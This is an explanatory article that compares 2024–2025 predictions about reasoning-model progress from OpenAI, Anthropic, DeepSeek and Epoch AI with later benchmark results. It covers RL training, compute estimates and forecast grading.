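# Predictions of reasoning-model progress from 2024–2025, compared with the models that followed

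## Reasoning models and the two kinds of prediction made about them

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI released the first widely used one, o1, in September 2024 and announced a successor, o3, that December. The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and published an account of how it had trained the model.

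After o3 quickly followed o1, many developers and outside forecasters predicted fast progress. Some predictions were about how much models would improve each year, and others were about how much they would improve with each tenfold increase in training computation. People often confused the two, but one kind of prediction can come true while the other fails.

### Training a reasoning model

Language models work on tokens, pieces of text about as long as a short word. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model predicts the next token of a very large body of text, and after each batch of predictions the training program adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers inside it) to make the correct tokens more probable. This gives the model broad knowledge but does not make it good at long arguments. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, notes in a primer on reasoning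 models that asking an older model such as the original GPT-4 to think for longer soon stops helping.

Reinforcement learning (RL) is the training stage that changes this. The model tries tasks, and the training program adjusts it towards attempts that earn a reward. For reasoning models, the reward comes mostly from answers that a program can check. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the usual checkers: exact comparison with a known answer, compilers, unit tests (short programs that run a piece of code and compare its output with the right one) and proof checkers. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes an especially simple version, used for an experimental model called R1-Zero. The model earned one reward for a correct final answer and another for putting its working between the right markers, but the working itself was not graded.

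In a simplified round of training, the model writes 16 attempts at one maths problem, and the checker gives each correct attempt a 1 and each wrong one a 0. If 4 of the 16 are correct, the average reward is 0.25. DeepSeek's algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization, subtracts that average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, here 0.43. Each correct attempt then has a weight of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58, and the program makes the tokens of the correct attempts more probable and those of the wrong ones less so. If all 16 attempts are correct, or all 16 are wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. A developer therefore needs problems that the model solves only some of the time, and harder ones as the model improves.

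During this training R1-Zero's answers grew steadily longer, although no reward depended on length. Presumably longer working more often ended in a correct answer.

The need for a checker also limits what the method can readily teach. *SARL* (2026) describes a "bottleneck of verifiability" in fields where no agreed right answer exists. Epoch AI's primer contrasts mathematical proof, which a program can verify easily, with video editing, where someone has to watch and judge the result. Most of the checkable predictions from 2024 and 2025 concern mathematics, science questions and code, and they may be a poor guide to other kinds of work.

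### RL compute and inference compute

Compute is the amount of computation, which researchers usually count in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). RL compute is the amount a developer uses in the reinforcement-learning stage, counted apart from pretraining. Inference compute is the amount used each time someone runs the model, and it grows with the number of tokens the model writes. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI's announcement of o1, draws the same distinction under the names train-time and test-time compute, and charts exam accuracy against each.

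Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* estimates the RL stage of Phi-4-reasoning, a small Microsoft model, as 90 rounds of 64 problems with 8 attempts per problem, or 46,080 attempts in total. At a guessed 10,000 tokens per attempt, the model wrote about 460 million tokens in the whole stage. Microsoft had to pay for those tokens once, but every 10,000-token reply to a user adds another 10,000. After some 46,000 questions, not many for a popular chatbot, the model has written as many tokens for users as it did in the RL stage. Training still takes several times more compute per token than use, because the program also has to compute the adjustments to the model. Letting the model write 30,000 tokens per reply would triple the cost of every question without changing the RL compute.

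R1-Zero's RL stage involved about 5.3 million attempts, 115 times as many as in the Microsoft case. DeepSeek ran 10,400 rounds of 32 problems, with 16 attempts at each problem.

The two kinds of compute are easy to confuse because RL teaches a model to make good use of a long chain of steps. When a new model scores higher than the last one, it may have learned to reason better, or it may be writing several times as many tokens per question, or both. The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, separates the two by comparing a reasoning model with its predecessor at the same number of tokens. He attributes any gap at equal length to RL, and the further gain from longer answers to inference compute.

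### Straight lines and ceilings

Charts of scores against compute usually have a logarithmic horizontal axis, on which each step to the right multiplies compute by ten. If the points fall on a straight line, the relation is log-linear: the score rises by a constant amount for each tenfold increase in compute. As a formula,

score = S₀ + b × log₁₀(C / C₀),

where S₀ is the score at some starting amount of compute C₀, and b is the gain per tenfold. A straight line on such a chart can look like steady progress, but each equal step up costs ten times as much as the one before.

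On a test scored from 0 to 100%, a straight-line trend can't continue indefinitely. A hypothetical model that starts at 30% and gains 15 points with each tenfold increase in compute would reach 45% with ten times the compute, 60% with a hundred times and 90% with ten thousand times. Another tenfold increase would put it at 105%, so the curve must bend at some point before then.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, use an S-shaped curve that has the bend built in:

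R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B).

R₀ is the score before RL, and A is the ceiling, the score that the training recipe approaches as compute grows. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half the total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve climbs. With invented values (R₀ = 20%, A = 80%, C_mid = 100 units, B = 0.5), the curve runs as follows:

| RL compute (invented units) | Score | Gain from the last tenfold |
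| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 25.5% | |
| 10 | 34.4% | about 9 points |
| 100 | 50.0% | about 16 points |
| 1,000 | 65.6% | about 16 points |
| 10,000 | 74.5% | about 9 points |
| 100,000 | 78.2% | about 4 points |

A straight line through the middle three rows alone would forecast 81% for the next tenfold increase in compute and 97% for the one after. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted both shapes to their own training runs and found them often nearly indistinguishable over the range of compute used for the fit. The shapes diverge only beyond that range, where forecasters want to use them.

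The ceiling in this example is 80%, although the maximum score on the test is 100%. A ceiling applies to one recipe, meaning a particular model, algorithm and set of problems. Khatri and colleagues found that some changes to the recipe, such as a different training objective, a larger model or room for longer answers, moved the ceiling, while others mostly changed how fast the model reached it. A run that stops improving therefore shows that one recipe has reached its ceiling, but it is much weaker evidence that RL in general has.

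### Gain per year and gain per tenfold

If RL compute were the only thing that changed, the predicted gain per year would equal the predicted gain per tenfold increase in compute, multiplied by the number of tenfold increases in a year.

Suppose a model's score rises by a modest 8 points with each tenfold increase in RL compute. Its developer starts with an RL stage of 1 unit, when the largest training run anyone can afford is 100 units. (These scores and starting amounts are invented.) The developer multiplies RL compute by ten every four months, while the largest affordable run grows fourfold a year, the rate Epoch AI gives for training compute overall.

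| Month | RL compute | Largest affordable run | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 100 | 30.0% |
| 4 | 10 | 159 | 38.0% |
| 8 | 100 | 252 | 46.0% |
| 12 | 400 | 400 | 50.8% |
| 24 | 1,600 | 1,600 | 55.6% |
| 36 | 6,400 | 6,400 | 60.4% |

The third tenfold increase would need 1,000 units, but only 400 are available. After that, RL compute can grow no faster than everything else, which grows fourfold a year, or 0.6 of a tenfold increase on a log scale. The model gains almost 21 points in the first year and fewer than 5 in each of the next two, even though each tenfold increase in RL compute still adds 8 points.

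Extrapolating from the first year would have produced a badly wrong forecast for the second. It would also have been badly wrong to predict a slow first year because the gain in month 0 was only 8 points per tenfold increase.

The early increases in RL also add little to total training compute, which is why developers make them so quickly. *How Well Does RL Scale?* (Ord, 2025) calculates the effect on the total. If pretraining uses 100 units of compute and RL uses 1, a tenfold increase in RL raises the total from 101 to 110, or about 9%. A second tenfold increase makes RL as large as pretraining and brings the total to 200, still less than double the previous total. A third brings it to 1,100, which is 5.5 times as much. Each further tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total by nearly ten.

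Progress won't necessarily slow, because developers also improve pretraining, data and algorithms, and they can let models write more tokens per question. Epoch AI allows that such innovations may have caused most of the progress in reasoning models, in which case yearly gains could stay as large after the growth of RL compute slows. This also makes it hard to estimate the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute using released models, since their scores reflect all of these causes.

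### The yardsticks

The predictions, and the later claims about whether they came true, rest on a fairly small set of measures.

- AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a contest for strong high-school students with 15 questions per paper. Every answer is a whole number, so a program can mark it, and one question more or less moves the score on a paper by almost 7 points.
- FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of original, mostly unpublished mathematics problems. The hardest group, Tier 4, is meant to resemble research.
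- GPQA Diamond consists of 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics at the level of a doctoral student. With four options per question, guessing alone earns about 25%.
- Humanity's Last Exam has about 2,500 questions from specialists in many subjects, who tried to write ones that the models of 2024 could not answer.
- SWE-bench Verified takes 500 real problem reports from open-source software projects. The model has to change the code, and unit tests decide whether the change works.
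- ARC-AGI-1, from the non-profit ARC Prize, shows a few pairs of coloured grids and asks the model to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2 keeps that format with harder rules, and ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with small interactive games that come without instructions.
- METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length by how long a skilled person needs.
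- The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a single score per model that Epoch AI computes from results on many benchmarks, allowing for how hard each benchmark is.

Only the time horizon and the ECI have no maximum. On the other measures, progress will seem to slow as scores approach the maximum, whatever is happening to the models' abilities. On a percentage scale, a rise from 45 to 55 and a rise from 85 to 95 both count as ten points, but the first removes less than a fifth of the errors and the second removes two thirds.

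### What a prediction needs before anyone can grade it

Epoch AI's primer happens to contain a gradable forecast and an ungradable one side by side. The primer says to expect "much better results soon" as developers raise their RL budgets. It is hard to think of an outcome that would count against that. It also gives a chance of roughly 3 in 5 that by the end of 2027 an AI will outdo top mathematicians at proving theorems, and it spells out the contest: the AI takes a mathematical statement and has 30 days to find a correct proof or disproof, and it must succeed more often than any individual human would. This has a date and a measure, although someone would still have to decide which statements to use. (Since it is a probability, a failure in 2027 would not by itself show that the forecaster had judged badly. For that one needs a batch of such forecasts.)

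A prediction of improvement also needs a starting score, which depends on how the test was run. In its o1 announcement, OpenAI reported three scores for the same model on the same AIME papers: one for a single attempt at each problem, one for the most common answer among 64 attempts, and one for the answer a scoring program ranked highest among 1,000 attempts. A predicted gain of 20 points would lead to a different final score from each of these.

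Anyone can check a predicted gain per year if it specifies a measure, a date and a starting value, because the later scores are public. Checking a predicted gain per tenfold increase in RL compute also requires knowing how much RL compute the earlier and later models used, which most developers don't disclose.

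## What developers claimed after o1 and o3, September 2024 to April 2025

OpenAI predicted very little when it announced o1 on 12 September 2024. It planned to release "improved versions" of the model but gave no dates or scores. Later forecasters based their predictions on two charts in the announcement. In the caption, OpenAI wrote that o1's performance "smoothly improves with both train-time and test-time compute".

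### The two o1 charts

Both charts plot o1's accuracy on AIME with one attempt per problem, one against RL compute and the other against inference compute. Accuracy rises with compute in both. The compute axes are logarithmic but have no numbers, so nobody outside OpenAI knows how much compute each point represents. Readers can still try to estimate a slope, as Toby Ord and others later did, but they can't express the compute in FLOP or dollars.

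The two axes probably also cover very different amounts of compute. A commenter on *o1 a technical primer*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that a company can spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars on training and stay in business, but could not spend anything like that on each answer to a user.

The caption describes runs that OpenAI had already made, so it is a prediction only if the reader assumes that scores would keep rising with more compute than the chart shows. In that case, a run with ten times o1's RL compute and no better score would count against it. AIME was a poor test of this because scores had little room to rise. o1 already averaged 74% with a single attempt, and 93% when a scoring program chose among 1,000 attempts.

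OpenAI added that the constraints on scaling RL "differ substantially from those of LLM pretraining" and that it was still investigating them. It didn't say what the constraints were, though knowing them would have helped forecasters more than the charts did.

### o3's scores in December 2024

OpenAI presented o3 in a livestream on 20 December 2024, before releasing it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the new models began the "next phase" of AI (Goldman, 2024, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s new o3 ‘reasoning’ models begin the ‘next phase’*). In *o3, Oh My*, the blogger thezvi collected OpenAI staff's posts about the model from that week. Nat McAleese, an OpenAI researcher, said o3 resulted from "further scaling up reinforcement learning beyond o1". He reported scores of 87.7% on GPQA Diamond, where o1 had scored 78%, and 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified. He also reported a rating above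 2,700 on Codeforces, a site for programming contests, and 25% on FrontierMath, where the previous best was 2%.

o3's result on ARC-AGI-1, the coloured-grid puzzles, drew the most attention. ARC Prize ran the test itself on 100 unpublished tasks, at two levels of compute that OpenAI chose. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), o3 scored 75.7% with 6 samples (separate attempts) per task and 87.5% with 1,024. GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model before o1, had scored 5%.

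The smaller run took 33.5 million tokens in total and the larger one 5.7 billion. Dividing by the number of samples gives about 56,000 tokens per sample in both cases, so the extra compute bought more attempts at each puzzle and no longer reasoning within an attempt. With about 170 times as many tokens, the score rose by 11.8 points, or a little over 5 points for each tenfold increase in inference compute. (Both scores are fairly close to the maximum, where gains come harder.)

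The dollar costs for these runs are less reliable than the token counts. ARC Prize now lists $26 per task for the smaller run and $4,560 for the larger, and notes that it paid people about $5 per task. But OpenAI had set no price for o3 in December, so ARC Prize used the prices of other OpenAI models and updated its figures as new prices appeared. Willison's *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* (2024) recorded $6,677 for o3's cheaper run on 400 public puzzles, while ARC Prize's page now lists $66,772 for the same run.

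OpenAI had trained this o3 on 75% of the public ARC-AGI-1 training puzzles. Rhythm Garg, an OpenAI researcher, replied to critics that these puzzles were a tiny fraction of the training data and that nobody had tuned the final model for the test. That may well be right, and earlier record-holders had trained on far more ARC-style data. But ARC Prize had not tested a version of o3 trained without the puzzles, so it could not tell how many points they had added to its score.

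OpenAI ran the FrontierMath test itself and reported its own score. Mark Chen, its head of research, said in the livestream that o3 could get over 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings" (quoted in BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*), but he didn't say what those settings were. OpenAI's chart also showed a lower score for o3, roughly 7%, with no explanation of how the two differed. Even Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI described the result as 25.2% on the first attempt, without mentioning unusual amounts of compute.

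Unusually, OpenAI had paid for the FrontierMath benchmark. Epoch AI acknowledged in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that it had not been clear enough about this. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had access to the problems and solutions except for a holdout set. This is not evidence that OpenAI trained on them, but outsiders had to take more on trust than they did with ARC-AGI-1.

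OpenAI published the test conditions for the programming scores two months later in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025). It simulated Codeforces contests from the top division, using only contests held after the model's training data ended, with the full set of tests and realistic time and memory limits. An early checkpoint of o3 (a copy saved during development) reached a rating of 2724, above 99.8% of human competitors, compared with 1673 for o1.

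OpenAI also prepared a version of o1, called o1-ioi, for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. o1-ioi had extra RL on programming and used an elaborate procedure, written by OpenAI, for choosing among thousands of its answers. With both, it reached a Codeforces rating of 2214. o3 scored 510 points higher without the procedure, because it had learned during RL to do some of the same checking itself. For instance, it would write a slow but simple program and use it to check the results of its faster one. This is decent evidence that training, and not only extra attempts, had improved the model.

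On SWE-bench Verified, each model had five tries to produce a candidate patch, and o3 scored 22.8 percentage points higher than o1. If o3 scored 71.7%, o1 scored about 49%. OpenAI attributed the gain to "significantly greater compute resources" in training but gave no amounts. It used a later version of o3 for the Olympiad problems than for Codeforces, and the version it eventually released was different from both.

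### How soon the next models would come

On the day OpenAI announced o3, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown noted that o1 was only three months old and wrote, "We have every reason to believe this trajectory will continue." Jason Wei, also at OpenAI, took the three-month gap as a measure of progress under RL and that day called it "way faster than pretraining paradigm of new model every 1-2 years". Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark argued that month that scaling was continuing and that "if anything the curve has steepened", in a passage that Willison reproduced.

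Brown's statement is hard to test. It could mean that OpenAI would announce a new model every few months, that each would improve on the last by as much as o3 had on o1, or just that scores would keep rising. Only the last of these is safe, and it is too weak to be much of a prediction. Wei's statement is more specific. He would have been wrong if the next improvement as large as the one from o1 to o3 had taken a year or more, although people could still disagree about which benchmark to use to compare the two improvements. Clark didn't say what his curve measured, but he did say that one now had to count the compute used after training as well as during it.

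The three-month figure understates the gap between o1 and o3. David Dalrymple, an AI researcher who posts as Davidad, observed that OpenAI delayed its o1 announcement for safety testing but announced o3 before testing it. thezvi put the real gap at four to five months. For users, the gap was seven months, since OpenAI released an early version of o1 on 12 September 2024 and o3 on 16 April 2025. In December, Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* (2024) had reported that OpenAI expected to begin releasing the new models in late January, starting with the smaller o3-mini. Seven months is still much shorter than one to two years, so Wei's comparison still holds, but anyone who extrapolated one such jump every three months assumed a rate more than twice the one users saw.

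thezvi also doubted that the pace could last. OpenAI had got part of the gain by spending over $1,000 on a single task, and "you can't pull that trick that many more times in a row". He expected an equally large step to take substantially longer, unless o3 itself sped up AI research. The argument is sound as far as it goes, but the ARC-AGI-1 results suggest that the trick accounted for only part of the improvement. o3 scored 75.7% with six samples per task. Even that run used some 335,000 tokens on each small puzzle, though, so it was hardly cheap.

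A month later, Altman tried to temper expectations. On 20 January 2025, *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations as rumors swirl* (Nolan, 2025) reported that he was responding to rumours that OpenAI had secretly built AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can).

### Amodei on the start of the curve

At the end of January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that progress was so fast because RL on reasoning was "very early on the scaling curve". He said developers were still spending little on it, and "spending $1M instead of $0.1M is enough to get huge gains". He added that they were rushing to raise that spending to hundreds of millions of dollars and then billions.

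Amodei's claim is about the gain from each tenfold increase in spending. He says the gain per year was high because the early increases were cheap, but there are only three tenfold increases between $1 million and $1 billion. He didn't claim that the pace of early 2025 would last, and his argument doesn't imply it.

He gave no scores to support the claim of huge gains. Checking it would require two models with the same pretraining, one with $100,000 of RL and one with $1 million, tested with the same number of tokens per answer. Anthropic may have had such pairs, but it didn't publish them. The claim also supported his wider argument for keeping advanced chips from China. If reasoning models were temporarily cheap to make, DeepSeek's R1 was no sign that the chip controls had failed.

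Amodei said the industry was at a "crossover point", where several companies could turn a strong pretrained model into a good reasoning model. He expected this to "rapidly cease to be true" as everyone spent more. If companies with modest budgets were still releasing competitive reasoning models a year or two later, his prediction would have been wrong, or at least the "rapidly" part would have been.

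Amodei was also more specific than most about yearly progress. In an example with made-up numbers, he supposed that a model costing $1 million to train might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%, a gain of 20 points for each tenfold increase in spending. Separately, he guessed that better algorithms and hardware made each dollar go about four times as far every year. That is 0.6 of a tenfold increase, so in his example a developer would gain 12 points a year without spending more, and any increase in spending would add to that.

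His boldest forecast in the essay was that AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027, and would require millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars. He named no test for judging whether such AI had arrived, and the forecast also depends on much more than RL.

### Contest rankings and the share of code

In February 2025, Altman told an audience at the University of Tokyo that OpenAI's first reasoning model had been about the millionth-best competitive programmer in the world, a later one had reached the top 10,000, and o3 was 175th. He said an internal model now ranked around 50th, and "maybe we'll hit number one by the end of this year". The Rundown AI's newsletter *DeepMind's AI math genius* reported the same figures at the time.

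Progress in these rankings is hard to extrapolate. Moving from 50th to first means overtaking only 49 people, compared with 125 for moving from 175th to 50th, but those 49 are the hardest to beat. Altman was also referring to an internal benchmark, which outsiders can't inspect. The fair test is a public contest against the best humans, and those results have varied by contest. At the 2025 AtCoder World Tour Finals in Japan, a human narrowly beat an OpenAI model in one division, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition*. In 2026, an OpenAI system beat every finalist in another division, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026).

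In the same talk, Altman made two qualifications that most headlines left out. He said that a model trained with RL "doesn't get better at everything", only in certain dimensions, and that a lot of research remained before OpenAI would have a coding agent, a system that carries out programming work on its own. Most paid programming work lacks the precise statement and set of tests that come with a contest problem.

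Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, was less careful, or was reported less carefully. Asked on an Indian YouTube show about a claim by Anthropic, he predicted that AI would surpass human coders "forever" by the end of the year, according to Business Today's *'Not 2027, coding will be automated as early as...'* (16 March 2025). Outlook Business' *AI to Surpass Human Coders by Year-End, Says OpenAI CPO Kevin Weil* describes the same remark as a claim about competitive coding benchmarks, which would make it Altman's forecast without the "maybe". If Weil meant that coding would be automated, as the Business Today headline says, he was predicting something far larger, and an AI winning a programming contest would not show that he was right.

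In March 2025, Amodei made a forecast about ordinary programming at an event of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. He said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and perhaps essentially all of it within twelve. That put the deadline for 90% between June and September 2025, and the deadline for essentially all code in March 2026. He expected programmers to keep specifying what the software should do.

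His forecast gives a percentage and two dates, but it is still hard to grade because he didn't say whose code he meant. The share at Anthropic could pass 90% while the share across all the world's software companies stayed far below it. Grading the forecast also requires deciding what to count, since a programmer may accept a suggestion and then rewrite half of it, or the model may produce thousands of lines that nobody keeps. A high share wouldn't show that the model could do the job unaided, because a person might still have planned the work and corrected each piece.

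### The released o3

OpenAI released o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini, on 16 April 2025. In its most direct statement about scaling, OpenAI (2025) wrote in the accompanying post that its RL work had pushed "an additional order of magnitude in both training compute and inference-time reasoning" and that it could "still see clear performance gains". Epoch AI took this to mean that the compute used for reasoning training grew tenfold between o1 and o3, and most later estimates start from that interpretation.

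OpenAI didn't disclose either amount, so the tenfold increase can't be verified. Its statement doesn't show how much the increase in training compute improved performance, because OpenAI raised inference compute by the same factor. OpenAI also said that o3 outperformed o1 in ChatGPT at the same cost and waiting time. If true, this suggests that some of the improvement came from training, but better engineering or a better pretrained model could produce the same result, and OpenAI didn't say whether o3 and o1 shared a pretrained model.

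The size of the improvement from o1 to o3 depends heavily on the measure. External experts found that o3 made 20% fewer major errors than o1 on difficult real-world tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, an earlier version of o3 scored 22.8 points higher than o1, which amounts to about 45% fewer failures. A forecaster could have defended using either figure, or rejecting both, as a single estimate of the effect of ten times the RL compute.

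Soon after the release, ARC Prize and Epoch AI tested the publicly available model. Its scores were well below those from December.

| Test | o3 as shown in December 2024 | o3 as released in April 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 75.7% with 6 samples per task, 87.5% with 1,024 | 41% at low effort, 53% at medium |
| ARC-AGI-2 | no published score | 1.9% at low effort, 2.9% at medium |
| FrontierMath | just over 25% | about 10% |

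"Effort" is a setting that controls how long the released model reasons. ARC Prize also tried the high setting, but o3 returned answers to only 37 of the 100 ARC-AGI-1 tasks and got 82% of those right. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) explains that this figure is misleading because the model finished the easier tasks first. In December ARC Prize had guessed that o3 might score under 30% on ARC-AGI-2 even at high compute. The released model scored far below 30%, although nobody ran it with close to 1,024 samples.

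ARC Prize used its unpublished ARC-AGI-1 tasks both times, so the choice of problems does not explain the fall from 75.7% to 53%. OpenAI confirmed that the released o3 was a different model, tuned for chat and product use, and that it offered less inference compute than was available in December. OpenAI had also not trained the new model directly on ARC-AGI puzzles, though its training data probably included some from public web pages. ARC Prize had no way to test these changes separately. The fall could be mostly due to the reduction in compute, or the lack of direct training on the puzzles could account for a good part of it.

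The FrontierMath problems had also changed. OpenAI's December score was for a version dated 26 November 2024. Epoch AI's later tests used 290 private problems from a version dated 28 February 2025, according to a description archived by Our World in Data. Besiroglu had described the earlier benchmark as roughly 25% undergraduate-level, 50% graduate-level and 25% research-level problems. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* gives the later mix as 20% undergraduate-level, 40% graduate-level and 40% research-level.

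One can work out how much the harder mix could matter. Let a, b and c be the fractions of the undergraduate, graduate and research problems that a model solves. Then

old score = 0.25a + 0.50b + 0.25c

new score = 0.20a + 0.40b + 0.40c = 0.8 × (old score) + 0.2c.

Since c can't be negative, a model that solves the same fraction of new problems as old ones at each difficulty level keeps at least four fifths of its old score. A score of 25.2% would fall to 20.2% at worst, but Epoch AI measured about 10%. Unless the new problems were also harder within each level, the rest of the gap must come from differences in the model or the compute.

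Compute is the more likely cause. *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”* (Gülen, 2025) reported OpenAI's statement that it had "tuned for speed" the o3 it released. Chen's 25% came from settings that deliberately used a lot of compute. The lower figure on OpenAI's December chart, roughly 7%, also supports this explanation. If that was o3 with an ordinary amount of compute, the released model did slightly better than the December version.

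The choice of score affected how o3 compared with forecasts. Besiroglu had predicted a FrontierMath score of 25% by the end of 2025, with an 80% chance that it would fall between 14% and 60%. In December 2024 he judged that o3 had arrived about a year early. But the model released in April 2025 scored 10%, which was below the bottom of his range with eight months left in the forecast period.

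## Outside estimates of how long fast scaling could last, January to May 2025

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, a month after OpenAI announced o3. R1 was the first strong reasoning model whose developer had published the training method. OpenAI's charts had no numbers on their compute axes, so outsiders trying to work out how much further RL compute could grow mostly began by estimating how much DeepSeek had used.

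### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of which are active for any one token. It first made R1-Zero by applying RL directly to this base. It skipped the usual step of first showing the model worked solutions because its researchers suspected that imitating people would keep the model from finding its own methods.

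*DeepSeek-R1* reports that R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 rounds of training. Taking the most common of several answers to each problem raised it to 86.7%. On MATH, a set of problems in five levels of difficulty, accuracy on the three easiest levels soon reached 90 to 95% and stayed there. On the hardest level, it rose from about 55% to about 90%.

The curve that forecasters had in early 2025 covered about 8,000 rounds. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, thought it looked roughly log-linear. However, it does not directly show the gain per tenfold increase in RL compute, because answers grew longer during the run and later rounds therefore used more compute than earlier ones. The final rounds are even harder to interpret because DeepSeek raised the maximum answer length from 32,768 tokens to 65,536 at round 8,200. Accuracy and answer length both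 jumped at that point, so some of the final score probably comes from inference compute.

R1-Zero's working was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek went back to the base model and used four stages:

1. It trained the model on a few thousand readable examples of reasoning.
2. It ran RL on checkable problems, with an extra reward for staying in one language.
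3. It had the resulting model write many solutions, kept the correct ones, and trained the base model afresh on about 600,000 of them plus 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other tasks.
4. It ran another 1,700 rounds of RL, and in the last 400 it also rewarded helpful and harmless answers.

R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, barely more than R1-Zero and about the same as o1, which scored 79.2%. o1 led on GPQA Diamond, 75.7% to 71.5%. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* compared the two models on the 11 benchmarks with scores for both and found o1 ahead on six. Forecasters therefore treated R1's training as a rough guide to o1's.

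### Three figures for the cost of the same training

Ege Erdil made the Epoch AI estimate soon after R1's release. He multiplied the number of attempts by their length and by the computation per token:

8,000 rounds × 1,024 problems × 64 attempts × 4,000 tokens ≈ 2.1 trillion tokens

2.1 trillion tokens × 37 billion parameters × 8 FLOP ≈ 6 × 10²³ FLOP

The 8 FLOP per parameter per token include 4 for generating the token and 4 for computing the adjustments to the model. Pretraining V3 had taken about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so RL used about 20% as much compute as pretraining. Pretraining had taken 2.66 million GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour) on Nvidia's H800 chips, which comes to $5.3 million at $2 an hour. RL would therefore have cost about $1 million if the chips worked as efficiently as they did during pretraining.

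Erdil read the number of rounds and the answer length off DeepSeek's charts. The paper did not then say how many problems each round used or how many attempts the model made at each, so he took figures of 1,024 problems and 64 attempts from earlier DeepSeek work and called this the biggest uncertainty in his calculation. He thought the real number of problems might be half as large. DeepSeek later disclosed that it had used 32 problems with 16 attempts each, which makes 512 attempts per round instead of the 65,536 Erdil had assumed.

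DeepSeek first disclosed R1's training cost in September 2025, according to Reuters' *DeepSeek's Hit AI Model Cost Much Less to Train than Reported* (2025). Training R1-Zero used 512 chips for 198 hours, or about 101,000 GPU-hours, which cost $202,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. Later stages brought the total to $294,000. This was in addition to roughly $6 million for the base model, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. Erdil's estimate of $1 million was therefore between three and four times too high, which is surprisingly close given that one of its inputs was off by a factor of 128.

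A second error had partly cancelled the first. Here are three ways to measure R1-Zero's RL stage:

| Basis | RL stage | Share of pretraining |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI's estimate in early 2025 | 6 × 10²³ FLOP | about 20% |
| The GPU-hours DeepSeek disclosed | 101,000 GPU-hours | 3.8% |
| Epoch AI's formula with the disclosed settings | about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP | about 0.2% |

(The last row keeps Erdil's 4,000 tokens per attempt. If the true average was two or three times that, the share would still probably be below 1%.)

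Khatri and colleagues report a figure of 3.75% of pretraining compute, which comes from dividing 100,000 GPU-hours by 2.66 million. Their percentage compares chip time, whereas Erdil's 20% compares the number of arithmetic operations.

The last two rows differ because chips do much less arithmetic per hour during RL. In pretraining, a chip can process all the tokens of a text at once, but in RL the model has to write its answers one token at a time, which leaves much of the chip idle. By the table's figures, a chip did about one-eighteenth as much arithmetic in an hour of RL as in an hour of pretraining. V3's pretraining had used about 23% of the chips' theoretical capacity, so RL used little more than 1%. Erdil had rejected 5% as unrealistically low.

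Chip time is the better measure for estimating how long RL can keep growing, because a developer's chips and money are limited and an idle chip costs as much as a busy one.

### Epoch AI's forecast of May 2025

In May 2025, Josh You published the most explicit outside forecast. He argued that RL compute was growing much faster than total training compute, so it would soon catch up and could then grow no faster than the total.

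He began with the tenfold increase in compute from o1 to o3, which OpenAI had shown on a chart of AIME accuracy against compute. Nobody explained whether the axis meant RL compute or all training compute. He inferred that it meant RL compute, because the leftmost version of o1 on the chart had 10,000 times less compute than o3 and still scored around 25%. A model with that little total training compute would probably have done very badly on AIME. His inference seems right to me arithmetically, but it doesn't establish what OpenAI counted as RL compute.

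He then needed an absolute level for RL compute. He had Erdil's figure of 6 × 10²³ FLOP for R1, and he calculated about 10²³ for Llama-Nemotron Ultra, an Nvidia model whose RL stage took 140,000 GPU-hours. The RL stage of Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning used less than 10²⁰. The Nvidia and Microsoft models were first trained on worked solutions from other reasoning models, so their RL stages may be a poor guide to o1 or o3. Amodei's remark that spending on RL was still small also suggested a level well below that of the largest training runs, which exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP. The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever* gives xAI's Grok 3 as an example of such a run.

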